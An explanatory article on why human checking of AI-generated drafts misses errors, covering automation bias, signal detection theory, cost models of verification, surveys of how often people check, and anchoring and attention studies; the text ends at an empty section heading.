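# Why checking AI output does not guarantee that errors are found

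## What checking AI output involves, and where it can fail

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. They misread figures, misapply rules, leave out things that matter and cite sources that do not exist. Institutions that let people work with these models therefore tend to require a person to check the output before anyone relies on it. Universities now give this advice to students, employers to staff and professional bodies to members, as Rowe notes in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* (2026). Names for this practice include verification, human oversight and keeping a "human in the loop". Psychologists and engineers studied it long before language models existed, because the operators of industrial plants and aircraft had to watch over automatic systems in much the same way. Its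 value depends on how many errors the reviewer stops, which can be few even when the reviewer is careful.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to review figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions, one value to check, and a short list of rules. For example, the value had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes. A reviewer could find the value in the table under the right year and mark it correct, even though it covers only some of the company's sites.

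A person can do what most people mean by checking and still miss an error. In one study, participants had the claim, the source and the rules on one screen. When spotting the error required understanding the rules, they caught it only 31% of the time, compared with 82% for a slip such as two confused digits. They probably did not miss errors because they rushed, since they spent an average of 55 seconds on screens they judged wrongly, the same as on those they judged rightly.

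These were seeded errors, which researchers place in the material on purpose so that they can count how many the reviewers find. Beck and colleagues wrote the wrong values by hand and modelled them on mistakes that a language model had made with such tables in earlier work. Their participants were crowdworkers, and an accountant would presumably do better on the rules. But checking one number against one table is much easier than checking a ten-page memo.

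### The steps of a review

To stop an error in an AI draft before it does harm, a reviewer has to complete several steps, each of which depends on the one before. She first has to make a verification attempt, which is any act of checking, such as rereading the text, opening a source or redoing a calculation. The attempt has to bring up evidence that could reveal the error. Searching a legal database will expose an invented court case, but rereading the paragraph will not unless the reviewer happens to know the case law. She then has to recognise that something is wrong, which the emissions reviewer failed to do, and correct it. If she does all of this before anyone acts on the output, she has intercepted the error.

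For errors of one type, the steps multiply:

share intercepted = *a* × *d* × *c*

An error type is a class of errors that the same kind of evidence would reveal. Examples are wrong digits, misapplied rules, omissions and invented sources.

The first factor, *a*, is the share of errors of that type that the reviewer tries to check. It varies with the content. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of the chatbot users surveyed said they always verify facts, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify, 51% selectively and 11% never. Both sets of figures are self-reported, and people may well check less than they think they do.

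The next quantity, *d*, is the share of checked errors that the reviewer recognises. It measures detection capacity, the chance that a given reviewer who has made a given check recognises an error of a given type. It covers two of the steps, reaching the evidence and seeing the error in it, and is close to zero when the check cannot reach the evidence. Human review has no single detection rate, because *d* varies with the reviewer, the check and the error.

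The last factor, *c*, is the share of recognised errors that the reviewer fixes correctly. It may often be close to 1, but a study of medical students suggests that this can't be assumed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 students prescribe medicines on a simulated system that could warn them of dangerous prescriptions. When a warning pointed to a genuine error, students still overrode it and made the error in 8.3% of scenarios. (Some of them may not have believed the warning, in which case they failed to recognise the error.) In 36 instances, students replaced a dangerous medicine with another of their own choosing, which could also be wrong, although their instructions were to leave it out.

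In an invented example, a batch of AI drafts contains 40 slips, such as wrong digits, and 20 rule errors. Reviewers recognise 80% of the slips they check and 30% of the rule errors, and they correctly fix every error they recognise, so *c* = 1. If they check 70% of the batch, they fix on average 40 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 22.4 slips and 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2 rule errors.

| | In the batch | *d* | Stopped, 70% checked | Stopped, all checked | Left after a complete check |
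|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 40 | 0.8 | 22.4 | 32 | 8 |
| Rule errors | 20 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 6 | 14 |
| Both | 60 | | 26.6 | 38 | 22 |

Moving from 70% to a complete check stops almost ten more slips but fewer than two more rule errors. Fourteen of the 20 rule errors still get through, and telling staff to check everything would not help, because they already do. Review also raises the share of errors that are rule errors, from a third before review to 64% (14 of 22) after it. People who rely on the reviewed drafts will therefore mostly meet the kind of error that reviewers are worst at seeing.

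The multiplication is exact if each share is calculated from the errors that reached that step. It can mislead when someone takes *d* from an experiment in which people had to judge every item and multiplies it by an *a* from an office where people choose what to check. Office workers may well pick the passages that look odd. If so, the errors they check are easier to spot than average, and their *d* is higher than in the experiment.

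### Leaning on the machine

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have two terms for what goes wrong when a person reviews an automated system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. The two overlap, and writers do not always distinguish them. In the formula, complacency mainly lowers *a*, because the reviewer stops looking. Automation bias can also lower *d*, since a reviewer may open the source and still defer to the machine's answer.

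Lyell and colleagues divide the results of automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem that the system did not point out, and an error of commission is following a wrong recommendation. Their experiment measured both, using scenarios that each contained one dangerous prescription. Students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios without a warning system and in 8.3% with a working one. In the faulty version, the system gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. Students then missed the danger in 77.8% of scenarios and left out the safe medicine in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without any warnings.

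The researchers had told all the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a drug reference built into the system. This instruction was not enough. The researchers could not measure how much it helped because every group received it. The faulty version also combined a false warning with a missing one, so some students may have stopped looking after dealing with the false warning, which would inflate the figure for omissions.

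The distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission also applies to language models, although they usually write the whole draft, unlike warning systems. A doctor who signs an AI-written note containing a wrong dose makes an error of commission, and one who does not notice that the note leaves out an allergy makes an error of omission.

Beck and colleagues use a different pair of terms for the errors of reviewers who judge suggestions one at a time. Undercorrection is accepting a wrong suggestion, and its rate is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept. Overcorrection is rejecting a right suggestion, and its rate is the share of right suggestions that they reject. Overcorrection can be just as common as undercorrection. In their experiment, one emissions table came with a correct value that looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for purchased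 electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

### Forty years of the same problem

The idea that people monitor a machine less well when it works well goes back at least to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers automated what they could and left people to do the rest, including watching the automatic system. Bainbridge called this ironic, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on her discipline, uses her definition of an irony as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

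Bainbridge concludes that the person monitoring an automated system has "an impossible task". She argues that even highly motivated people cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, so they will miss rare faults. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators must also judge whether the computer is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge asks on what basis an operator can overrule the machine if human judgement was inadequate for the decision in the first place.

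Only part of this applies to someone reviewing a draft. Bainbridge was writing about processes that run in real time, where the computer decides faster than anyone can follow, while a lawyer with an AI-written brief can spend all afternoon checking the cases. But the point about competence applies fully to anyone who uses a model for work they could not do themselves. Over time it may also apply to people who once could, since skills fade without practice.

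Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), discussed systems that more closely resemble today's chatbots. He described a hypothetical computer consultant that gathers data through its user, offers a solution and leaves the user to accept or reject it. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to overrule the machine. Woods argued that the user may have little real authority in practice. If the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for the user, the user may never override, whatever the circumstances. Other users find grounds to reject every solution. Woods called this a double bind of responsibility and authority. He noted that when people refer a problem to a human specialist, the specialist generally takes over both the responsibility and the authority. A professional who signs an AI draft under deadline and must answer for it is in much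 the same position as the user Woods described.

Woods also asked how well people can tell correct machine solutions from incorrect ones, and how much expertise they need to do so. Very little was known about this in 1985. He suggested modeling it with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise.

### Telling right from wrong, and raising the alarm

Signal detection theory describes a reviewer by two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong output from right output. The response criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before raising an alarm, given what the different mistakes would cost. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags and *F* the share of right outputs that the reviewer flags. In the standard version of the model,

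sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0. A higher criterion means a more reluctant reviewer. (Textbooks write sensitivity as *d*′, which is a different thing from the *d* of the interception formula.)

Suppose two reviewers check every statement and each flags 80% of the wrong ones. The first also flags 10% of the right statements, and the second flags 40%. Both have *d* = 0.8, but their sensitivities are about 2.1 and 1.1. The second reviewer reaches 80% by flagging statements more readily. In a document with 50 wrong statements and 950 right ones, both catch 40 of the wrong ones, but the first raises 95 false alarms and the second raises 380. Someone who flagged every statement would have a perfect *d* and no sensitivity. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without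 the false alarm rate.

The distinction also helps in interpreting experiments. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a value as wrong. Because flagging took more work, these participants did it less often, letting more wrong values through and rejecting fewer right ones. A shift in criterion would produce this pattern even if the participants were no worse at telling right from wrong. The steps of a review are therefore not quite separate in practice, since making corrections more laborious can change what reviewers are willing to flag.

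### Verification decay

The phrase "verification decay" appears to have no settled definition or clear origin. It can usefully mean a fall in the share of AI errors that human review stops, which can happen in different ways.

People may make fewer attempts, so that *a* falls. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) uses the phrase roughly in this sense. In sessions of 70 to 171 minutes, its 13 participants repaired faulty plans for a language model to carry out. They checked intermediate results carefully at first, but later accepted results that merely looked plausible, while their trust in the system's editing aids grew. The paper attributes the change to fatigue. All 13 came from one research laboratory and most knew language models well, so the finding is only a starting point for further research. The motive to check may also weaken over months. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes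 Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable systems make it harder and costlier for organisations to motivate the people who oversee them.

Detection may weaken instead, so that *d* falls even though people check as often as before. A reviewer who used to open each source may now only reread the summary. Reviewers can also become less able to spot errors. Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, reports a month-long study at the MIT Media Lab in which people who relied on AI to verify facts got worse at detecting misinformation on their own. Detection also depends on what the tool is designed to automate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compares tools for judging AI answers, draws on earlier research in which automating the search for information often helped people, while automating the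 decision made them more complacent and less able to detect errors.

Finally, errors may become harder to find even if the reviewer does not change. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that obvious hallucinations (a model's fabrications) are easy to catch, while plausible citations and mostly correct summaries go unnoticed. Rowe builds on this point, arguing that as models improve, the remaining errors are rare and well formed, and occur where independent checking was always hardest. In his account, students who check and find nothing learn that the tool is reliable, and they gradually stop checking because the effort brings no reward. If he is right, errors that are harder to find eventually lead people to check less often. He offers no data for this, though the mechanism is close to the one Bainbridge described in control rooms.

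When a larger share of the errors are hard to catch, reviewers can stop a smaller share overall even though they work exactly as before. In the invented batch, suppose a better model makes 10 slips instead of 40, and still makes 20 rule errors. Reviewers who check everything now stop 8 slips and 6 rule errors, or 14 errors out of 30. The share they stop has dropped from 63% to 47%, although fewer errors get past them (16, down from 22). An organisation that tracked only the overall share would think its reviewers were getting worse and might order them to check more. It would have to count the errors by type to find out what had happened.

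## Why reviewers check less, or not at all

Checking an AI draft takes time, so a reviewer who expects to find nothing has a reason to skip it. A simple cost comparison shows when skipping makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains an error and *L* the loss that finding it would avoid. With *d* again the chance that the check finds the error, the check is worth *p* × *d* × *L* on average, and it pays when

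*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of the check

Suppose that one draft in 20 contains an error (*p* = 5%), that acting on the error would cost £2,000, and that the check takes £20 worth of the reviewer's time. A reviewer who would find 80% of such errors gains £80 on average by checking. One who would find only 10% gains £10, so the check costs her more than it is worth. If a better model makes an error in only one draft in 100, even the good reviewer gains just £16, and the check no longer pays for her either. (Reviewers also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so *d* may fall along with *p*.)

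A reviewer therefore has less reason to check, and so checks less, when the system is more reliable or when she is worse at finding errors. At an error rate of 5%, she needs a *d* above 0.2 for this check to be worth her time. The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment, who caught 31% of the rule errors, would be above that threshold, but not by much.

Whether a reviewer checks depends on the loss she would bear. If her employer would lose £2,000 and she would bear a tenth of it, the good reviewer's check is worth £80 to the employer but £8 to her, and she will skip it. The employer would have to add £12 per check to make it worthwhile for her. If the error rate fell to 2%, the check would still pay for the employer, but the employer would have to add almost £17. This fits Bastani and Cachon's argument that reliable systems make oversight more expensive to motivate.

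Reviewers also have to guess *p*, and the errors they catch are a poor guide to it. If a reviewer with *d* = 0.1 checks 200 drafts, 10 of which contain an error, she finds one on average and may well conclude that only one draft in 200 is wrong. She would be right that her checks are not worth £20 each, since they save £2,000 once in 200 drafts, or £10 per draft. But she would underestimate the error rate by a factor of ten, and she might vouch for the drafts to a colleague who could have found the other nine errors. Rowe's students may be making this mistake when they check, find nothing and decide that the tool is reliable.

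### A model of workers who can delegate

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, turned this kind of comparison into a mathematical model, which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. A worker can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI. If she delegates, she chooses how much effort to spend on checking, and if she finds an error, she redoes the task from scratch. The net benefit of checking, which they call the verification surplus, is in slightly simplified notation

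surplus = (1 − *A*) × *d* × (*V* × *W* − *R*) − cost of the check

Here *A* is the chance that the AI gets the task right, *V* is what the worker gains from a success compared with a failure, *W* is the chance that she gets the task right herself, and *R* is the effort of redoing it. So 1 − *A* corresponds to *p*, and the bracketed term corresponds to *L*. Finding an error is worth less to a worker if fixing it takes a lot of effort or might fail. The chance of detecting an error rises with checking effort, but each extra bit of effort adds less.

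The worker in this model is rational. She knows how often the AI is right and how good she is, and she never gets tired or trusts the AI too much. These assumptions suit Huang and colleagues' aim, which is to show that oversight can weaken even when nobody is biased. A less helpful assumption is that she may miss AI errors but never raises a false alarm. Real reviewers do reject correct work, as the emissions experiment showed, and this makes checking less attractive than it looks in the model.

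Workers differ in execution efficiency, meaning how little effort they need to do the task themselves, and verification reliability, meaning how well they detect errors for a given amount of effort. Inefficient workers always delegate the task, and check the result only if they are good enough at checking. Efficient workers do the task themselves, unless they are so good at checking that delegating and checking suits them better.

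According to the paper, two workers with almost the same ability to check AI output can end up working in completely different ways. In its illustrative settings, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and workers get 75% right. Two workers are equally fast (efficiency 0.8 on the paper's scale), but one has a verification reliability of 0.35 and the other 0.36. The first does every task herself. The second delegates every task, puts in about three quarters of the maximum checking effort, catches about 35% of the AI's errors and ends up with about 74% of tasks right. She is slightly better off than if she had done the tasks herself, because checking takes her less effort. Her employer, who has more to lose from failures, would have been slightly better off if she had ignored the AI.

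But this jump is between doing the work oneself and delegating it with checks. Among workers who delegate anyway, checking rises from zero without a jump as verification reliability increases. With the same settings and an efficiency of 0.5, a worker with a verification reliability of 0.17 does no checking, one with 0.18 puts in about 1% of the maximum effort, and one with 0.25 puts in about 37%. So the model gives no reason to expect that, of two nearly equal reviewers with the same AI draft, one will check it thoroughly and the other not at all. The jump also depends on the worker's payoff being proportional to the share of tasks she delegates, which makes it best to delegate everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows faster than the share delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work and the transition became smooth.

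The effect of better AI seems more relevant to offices where everyone already uses it. For a worker with an efficiency of 0.5, any checking is worthwhile only above a verification reliability of about 0.18 if the AI is right 65% of the time, and about 0.63 if it is right 90% of the time. Better AI can even increase failures. A fast worker (efficiency 0.8) who cannot detect any AI errors does the work herself when the AI gets 65% of tasks right, and succeeds 75% of the time. When the AI gets 70% right, she delegates everything unchecked and succeeds 70% of the time, because the effort she saves now outweighs the extra failures for her.

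Huang and colleagues also considered a limit on the worker's time. Such a limit can leave too little time for manual work or thorough checking, which pushes the worker towards delegating or checking less. Workers delegate too much when they overestimate the AI and do more by hand when they underestimate it.

These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, and the paper offers little evidence that people behave this way. Its only exercise with real data uses a clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays to estimate that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate rests on a difference of one case, because the AI alone got 14 of the 38 completely right and the clinician with AI got 15. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to map data onto the model and say that it does not validate the model.

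### What people say they do

The most detailed figures on how much people check come from a hospital in Romania, where Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists between January and March 2026. Of these, 56 used tools such as ChatGPT for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries. These regular users reported that they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI text they used line by line against the source information before it went into the patient's record.

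The average gives a doctor who drafts two letters a week as much weight as one who drafts thirty, so it does not show that 30% of the AI text in the hospital's records went in unchecked. Clinicians may also have read the remaining text quickly, which is a weaker form of verification. Almost two thirds of the regular users (36 of 56) had at some point found an error that could have affected a patient's care.

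For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the population on age, income and other characteristics. In an open question, the researchers asked whether respondents check AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 24% said they rarely or never check, and 75% said they check at least sometimes, which includes anyone who checks just one answer in ten. Only 13% said they always check.

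Among the 153 chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust*, 67.3% agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", and 10.5% disagreed. Most were students, and many studied computing or engineering. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites two surveys that suggest much less checking. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. In the other, by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI output.

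So one survey can find that two thirds of people check AI output, and another that two thirds do not. The surveys sampled different people, but the difference in their questions probably matters as much. Someone who usually checks but sometimes relies on an unchecked answer could answer both surveys truthfully and be counted in both majorities. I would not average these numbers or infer a trend from them.

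More basically, self-reports may be inaccurate. People may forget what they skipped, and a clinician may not want to admit, even anonymously, that she put unread text into a patient's record. Stoiacovici and colleagues name both problems as limits of their study. Fewer than half of the staff they invited replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Even an honest answer shows only that someone tried to check. A respondent who runs a quick web search and one who reads the original documents can both say they checked, and neither can report the errors they missed.

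### Trust, past errors, time and stakes

In the cost comparison, trusting an AI means believing that *p* is low, so people who trust it more should check less. In the Romanian survey, regular users who had more trust in the AI's accuracy did tend to check a smaller share of the text. The rank correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that more trust always went with less checking and 0 would mean no such tendency.

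I think this result is weaker than it looks. Two of the five statements that measured trust were about checking. One was that AI output needs a word-by-word check before any use, and the other was that the respondent would trust an AI-written discharge summary after a brief read-through. Someone who checks little will tend to score high on this scale, whatever they think of the AI's accuracy. Checking less may also lead clinicians to trust AI more, as Stoiacovici and colleagues point out.

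*Verification Without Distrust* found almost no correlation between trust and checking (0.01). After excluding five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12, with a margin of error that included zero. The study measured trust and checking with single survey items, which are noisy, so it could easily have missed a weak link. Trust probably has some effect on checking, but these surveys do not establish how large it is.

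People do not seem to skip checks mainly because they are unaware that AI makes errors. The regular users in Romania rated their trust in the AI's accuracy at 44 out of 100 on average, and 73% of them worried about factual errors, about the same share as among their colleagues who did not regularly use AI. In the American survey, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

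People who have encountered errors in AI output report checking it more. In Romania, regular users who had found a clinically relevant error said they checked 74.1% of the text, compared with 63.5% for those who had not. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a similar difference among 411 AI users surveyed in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified output, compared with 80.8% of the others. Bad experiences may make people more careful, as some of the Americans described, but people who check more also find more errors, and that alone would produce the same difference.

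Other evidence suggests that a few errors may not change behaviour much. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed people living mainly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 49% said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some of the 31% seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw the example in it. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the AI's accuracy on early items made no difference to how people reviewed later ones.

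People who don't check AI output often cite the time and effort it takes. Some of the Americans said that they use AI to be quick, and that checking is an extra step or defeats the purpose. The Romanian clinicians estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes of paperwork a day. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that checking and editing use up part of such savings, but they did not compare the checking rates of busier and less busy clinicians. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which oversight often weakened under time pressure and mental load, as one would expect if those conditions make each minute of checking harder to spare.

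If people check less simply because checking is slow or expensive, those with slow connections or expensive mobile data should check less than others. In the African survey, Oyemike and colleagues found only a weak link, or none, between these problems and checking. This is slight, indirect evidence against that explanation, though people who put up with slow connections to use a chatbot may also care more than others about getting the answer right.

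People seem to check more when the stakes are higher. The Americans said they check when a topic is important, when the work is for a client, or when a mistake would embarrass them, and that they don't check when they use AI for entertainment. These are their own accounts of their behaviour, and nobody varied the stakes to test whether the accounts were accurate.

### When an organisation stands behind the AI

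Many people now use AI in the form of an airline's chatbot, a medical assistant or an employer's help system. The organisation's name might reassure them that someone has already checked the answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed existing studies for evidence on this in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*.

They separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They also distinguish attempting to verify from succeeding, which is the difference between *a* and *d*. Nearly all of the 18 studies they reviewed measured reliance, but by their classification only six looked at verification. When a study shows only that people followed a wrong answer, readers usually cannot tell whether those people skipped the check or made it and missed the error. Most of the studies also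 used other kinds of AI system. It is therefore still unclear whether an organisation's backing makes people check less.

The review found that cited sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues think this is because sources make checking easier. General warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one of the studies, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. That is unsurprising if most people already know that AI makes mistakes, because a warning that applies equally to every answer gives them no reason to check a particular one.

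Blanchard and colleagues also question whether people weigh up the effort of checking at all. People in a cooperative exchange seldom ask themselves whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. A customer who wants to change a booking is thinking about the booking and may never consider checking the answer she gets. If so, making the check easier would achieve little until something made her doubt the answer.

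### Selective checking

Checking less than everything can be sensible. Suppose that out of 100 drafts, 20 are on a topic where the AI makes an error 20% of the time, and the other 80 are on topics where it does so 1% of the time. On average, the 20 risky drafts contain 4 of the 4.8 errors, or 83%. With the good reviewer's *d* of 0.8 and the earlier costs, checking the other 80 would cost £1,600 in time and avoid about £1,280 in losses.

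The Romanian clinicians may be doing something like this. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may concentrate on the tasks and passages they consider error-prone and skim the rest, and that their survey cannot distinguish this from complacency. Because *a* is measured in errors, not pages, if clinicians check 70% of their AI text, that portion might contain nearly all of the errors or far fewer than 70% of them.

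Whether selective checking works depends on whether reviewers know where the errors are. In the American survey, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. A discharge summary that leaves out a diagnosis can read well, so a reviewer who checks only when something looks odd may not open the patient's file. Selective checking works better when the reviewer chooses what to check by topic or stakes, which she can judge before reading the draft.

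### Has anyone observed a decline?

These surveys questioned each person once, so they cannot show that anyone's checking has declined. The idea that people check less and less over months of use is an uncertain inference from the link between trust and checking, the cost comparison, and people's memories. Some of the Americans recalled checking at first and stopping as they came to trust the AI. But a participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* described the opposite change, saying, "I've started to critically question things much more."

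Participants in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* became less careful, but this happened within a single session. The MIT study that Conner-Simons reports measured how well people detected misinformation, not how often they checked.

Better evidence would come from following the same people for months and recording what they do. Blanchard and colleagues suggest tracking whether users consult sources or revise an answer. Researchers would also need to know how often the AI was wrong during that time, because it can be reasonable to check less when a system improves.

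When the AI makes an error in 5% of drafts, the good reviewer from the first example checks them all and misses a fifth of the errors, so one draft in 100 goes out wrong. When the AI's error rate falls to 1%, she stops checking, and one draft in 100 still goes out wrong. The share of errors she catches has fallen from 80% to zero. Her readers are neither better nor worse off with the improved AI, but she saves £20 on every draft.

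## Why reviewers look at the evidence and still miss the error

A reviewer can open the right source and still approve the wrong answer. In their prescribing experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) logged which drug references medical students opened and for how long. They used this log to separate students who never checked the references from students who checked them and still made the error.

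Each scenario listed three or eight medicines to prescribe, and a pharmacist had checked that the drug reference gave clear and sufficient information to identify the dangerous one. When the warning system was faulty, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. Fewer students then opened the dangerous medicine's entry than when they had no warnings, and 46% of those who did open it still prescribed the medicine. Of the students who opened the safe medicine's entry, 45.9% followed the false warning even though the entry contradicted it.

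Even without a warning system, 35% of the students who opened the right entry missed the danger. Students chose which entries to open, so the groups may differ in other ways. Still, the gap between 35% and 46% is modest, which suggests that people often fail to use evidence they have found, even with no automated suggestion to mislead them.

The log records that a student opened an entry, but not whether she read the relevant line. Students who followed the false warning spent 23.6% of their time in the references, compared with 29.7% for those who made no error. In a typical short scenario of 2 minutes 45 seconds, the difference is about ten seconds. The students had no time limit. Shallow reading probably explains some of the errors, although in the emissions experiment people spent as long on the screens they misjudged as on the others.

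One explanation from earlier research is that people who rely on automation put less mental effort into the information they open. A separate analysis of the same students partly supports this. Those who missed the dangerous medicine had a lower mental load than those who caught it, but those who obeyed the false warning did not differ from those who resisted it. Lack of effort therefore seems to explain overlooking a danger better than it explains following bad advice. Students shown a false warning already had an answer before they began to read.

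### Starting from someone else's answer

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a value or answer they saw first. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may ask whether it could be right, which is easier than working out what the right answer is. She then looks for evidence that bears on the AI's answer, reads ambiguous evidence as support, and stops once the answer seems acceptable. She may never consider the alternative she would have reached by herself.

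Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. How often the radiologists chose the correct category depended heavily on the suggestion.

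| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them, but the AI was simulated and was not a language model. There is also no figure for radiologists working alone, so the drop from 79.7% with right suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones combines the help from the right suggestions with the harm from the wrong ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

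Following the suggestions may also have been reasonable. A radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions out of ten has some reason to think that the system is very accurate. If she trusts it more than her own reading of a difficult image, she may defer to it even when her own reading is correct. The accuracy figures don't show whether radiologists deferred in this way or were anchored, meaning that the suggestion changed how they read the image.

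Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the tool's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this difference if the tool is rarely wrong. If the rates in the table held for a tool that was wrong in one case in 100, inexperienced radiologists would get 79.1% of cases right overall and very experienced ones 81.9%. A hospital could easily conclude that the two groups were equally good at reviewing the tool's suggestions, although the very experienced group would correct more than twice as many of its errors.

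People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This suggests that the problem lies partly in how people take advice, and that distrusting machines would not eliminate it.

A reviewer can also anchor on her own first impression. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reports, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers who ran the trial suggested that some doctors stuck to their initial diagnoses and dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test this. If they are right, having reviewers answer before they see the AI's suggestion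 could keep them from anchoring on it but lead them to anchor on their own answer instead.

### Passing over what one does not expect

People can also miss something in plain view when nobody has suggested an answer. In one experiment, Simons and Chabris showed people a video of two teams passing a ball and asked them to count one team's passes. About half failed to notice an actor in a gorilla suit who walked into the middle of the game. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue that the way vision normally works causes this error, and also causes proofreaders to miss typos and drivers to hit cyclists they have looked towards.

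In their account, the eyes rest on one point for about a quarter of a second, which is too short to identify everything nearby. In a display of scattered letters, about 17 might be close enough to read, but a person has time to identify at most 8 to 12 of them. What she is looking for guides her attention towards some items and away from others. If she does not recognise an item quickly, she drops it and moves on to the next. Afterwards she feels that she saw everything and has no cue to look again, because she experiences a best guess about the whole scene and is unaware of the parts she skipped.

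Expertise can make this worse. Researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked radiologists to search them for nodules, which are small, white and round. The radiologists missed the gorilla, which was large and black, although eye-tracking showed that they almost always looked at or near it. Wolfe and colleagues explain that the radiologists' knowledge of what nodules look like guided their attention to plausible nodules and away from anything else.

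Even people who are searching for the right thing can move on too soon. In another experiment, people searched pictures for specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for anything in a category, such as fruit. Recognising a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognising a shoe you have already seen. When the specific objects were much more common, people sped up and missed the category targets at seven times the rate of the specific ones. They had no reason to look at the lemon less often than the shoe, but they probably moved on before recognising it as a fruit.

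A reviewer told to look for "any errors" is searching for many different kinds of error. If most of the errors she meets are wrong digits, which she recognises at once, she may come to read too quickly to notice a misapplied rule. This is an extrapolation from searching pictures to reading text, and a reader can deliberately slow down, which someone searching a picture for a few seconds may not be able to do.

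An AI system's omissions can also affect where people look. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were incorrect. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its cases were chosen to include many AI errors. But the drop is consistent with the prescribing experiment, where students missed more dangerous medicines when the system failed to warn them than when they had no system.

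A reviewer who uses an AI draft as her checklist can confirm every sentence in it and still miss what it leaves out.

### When errors are rare

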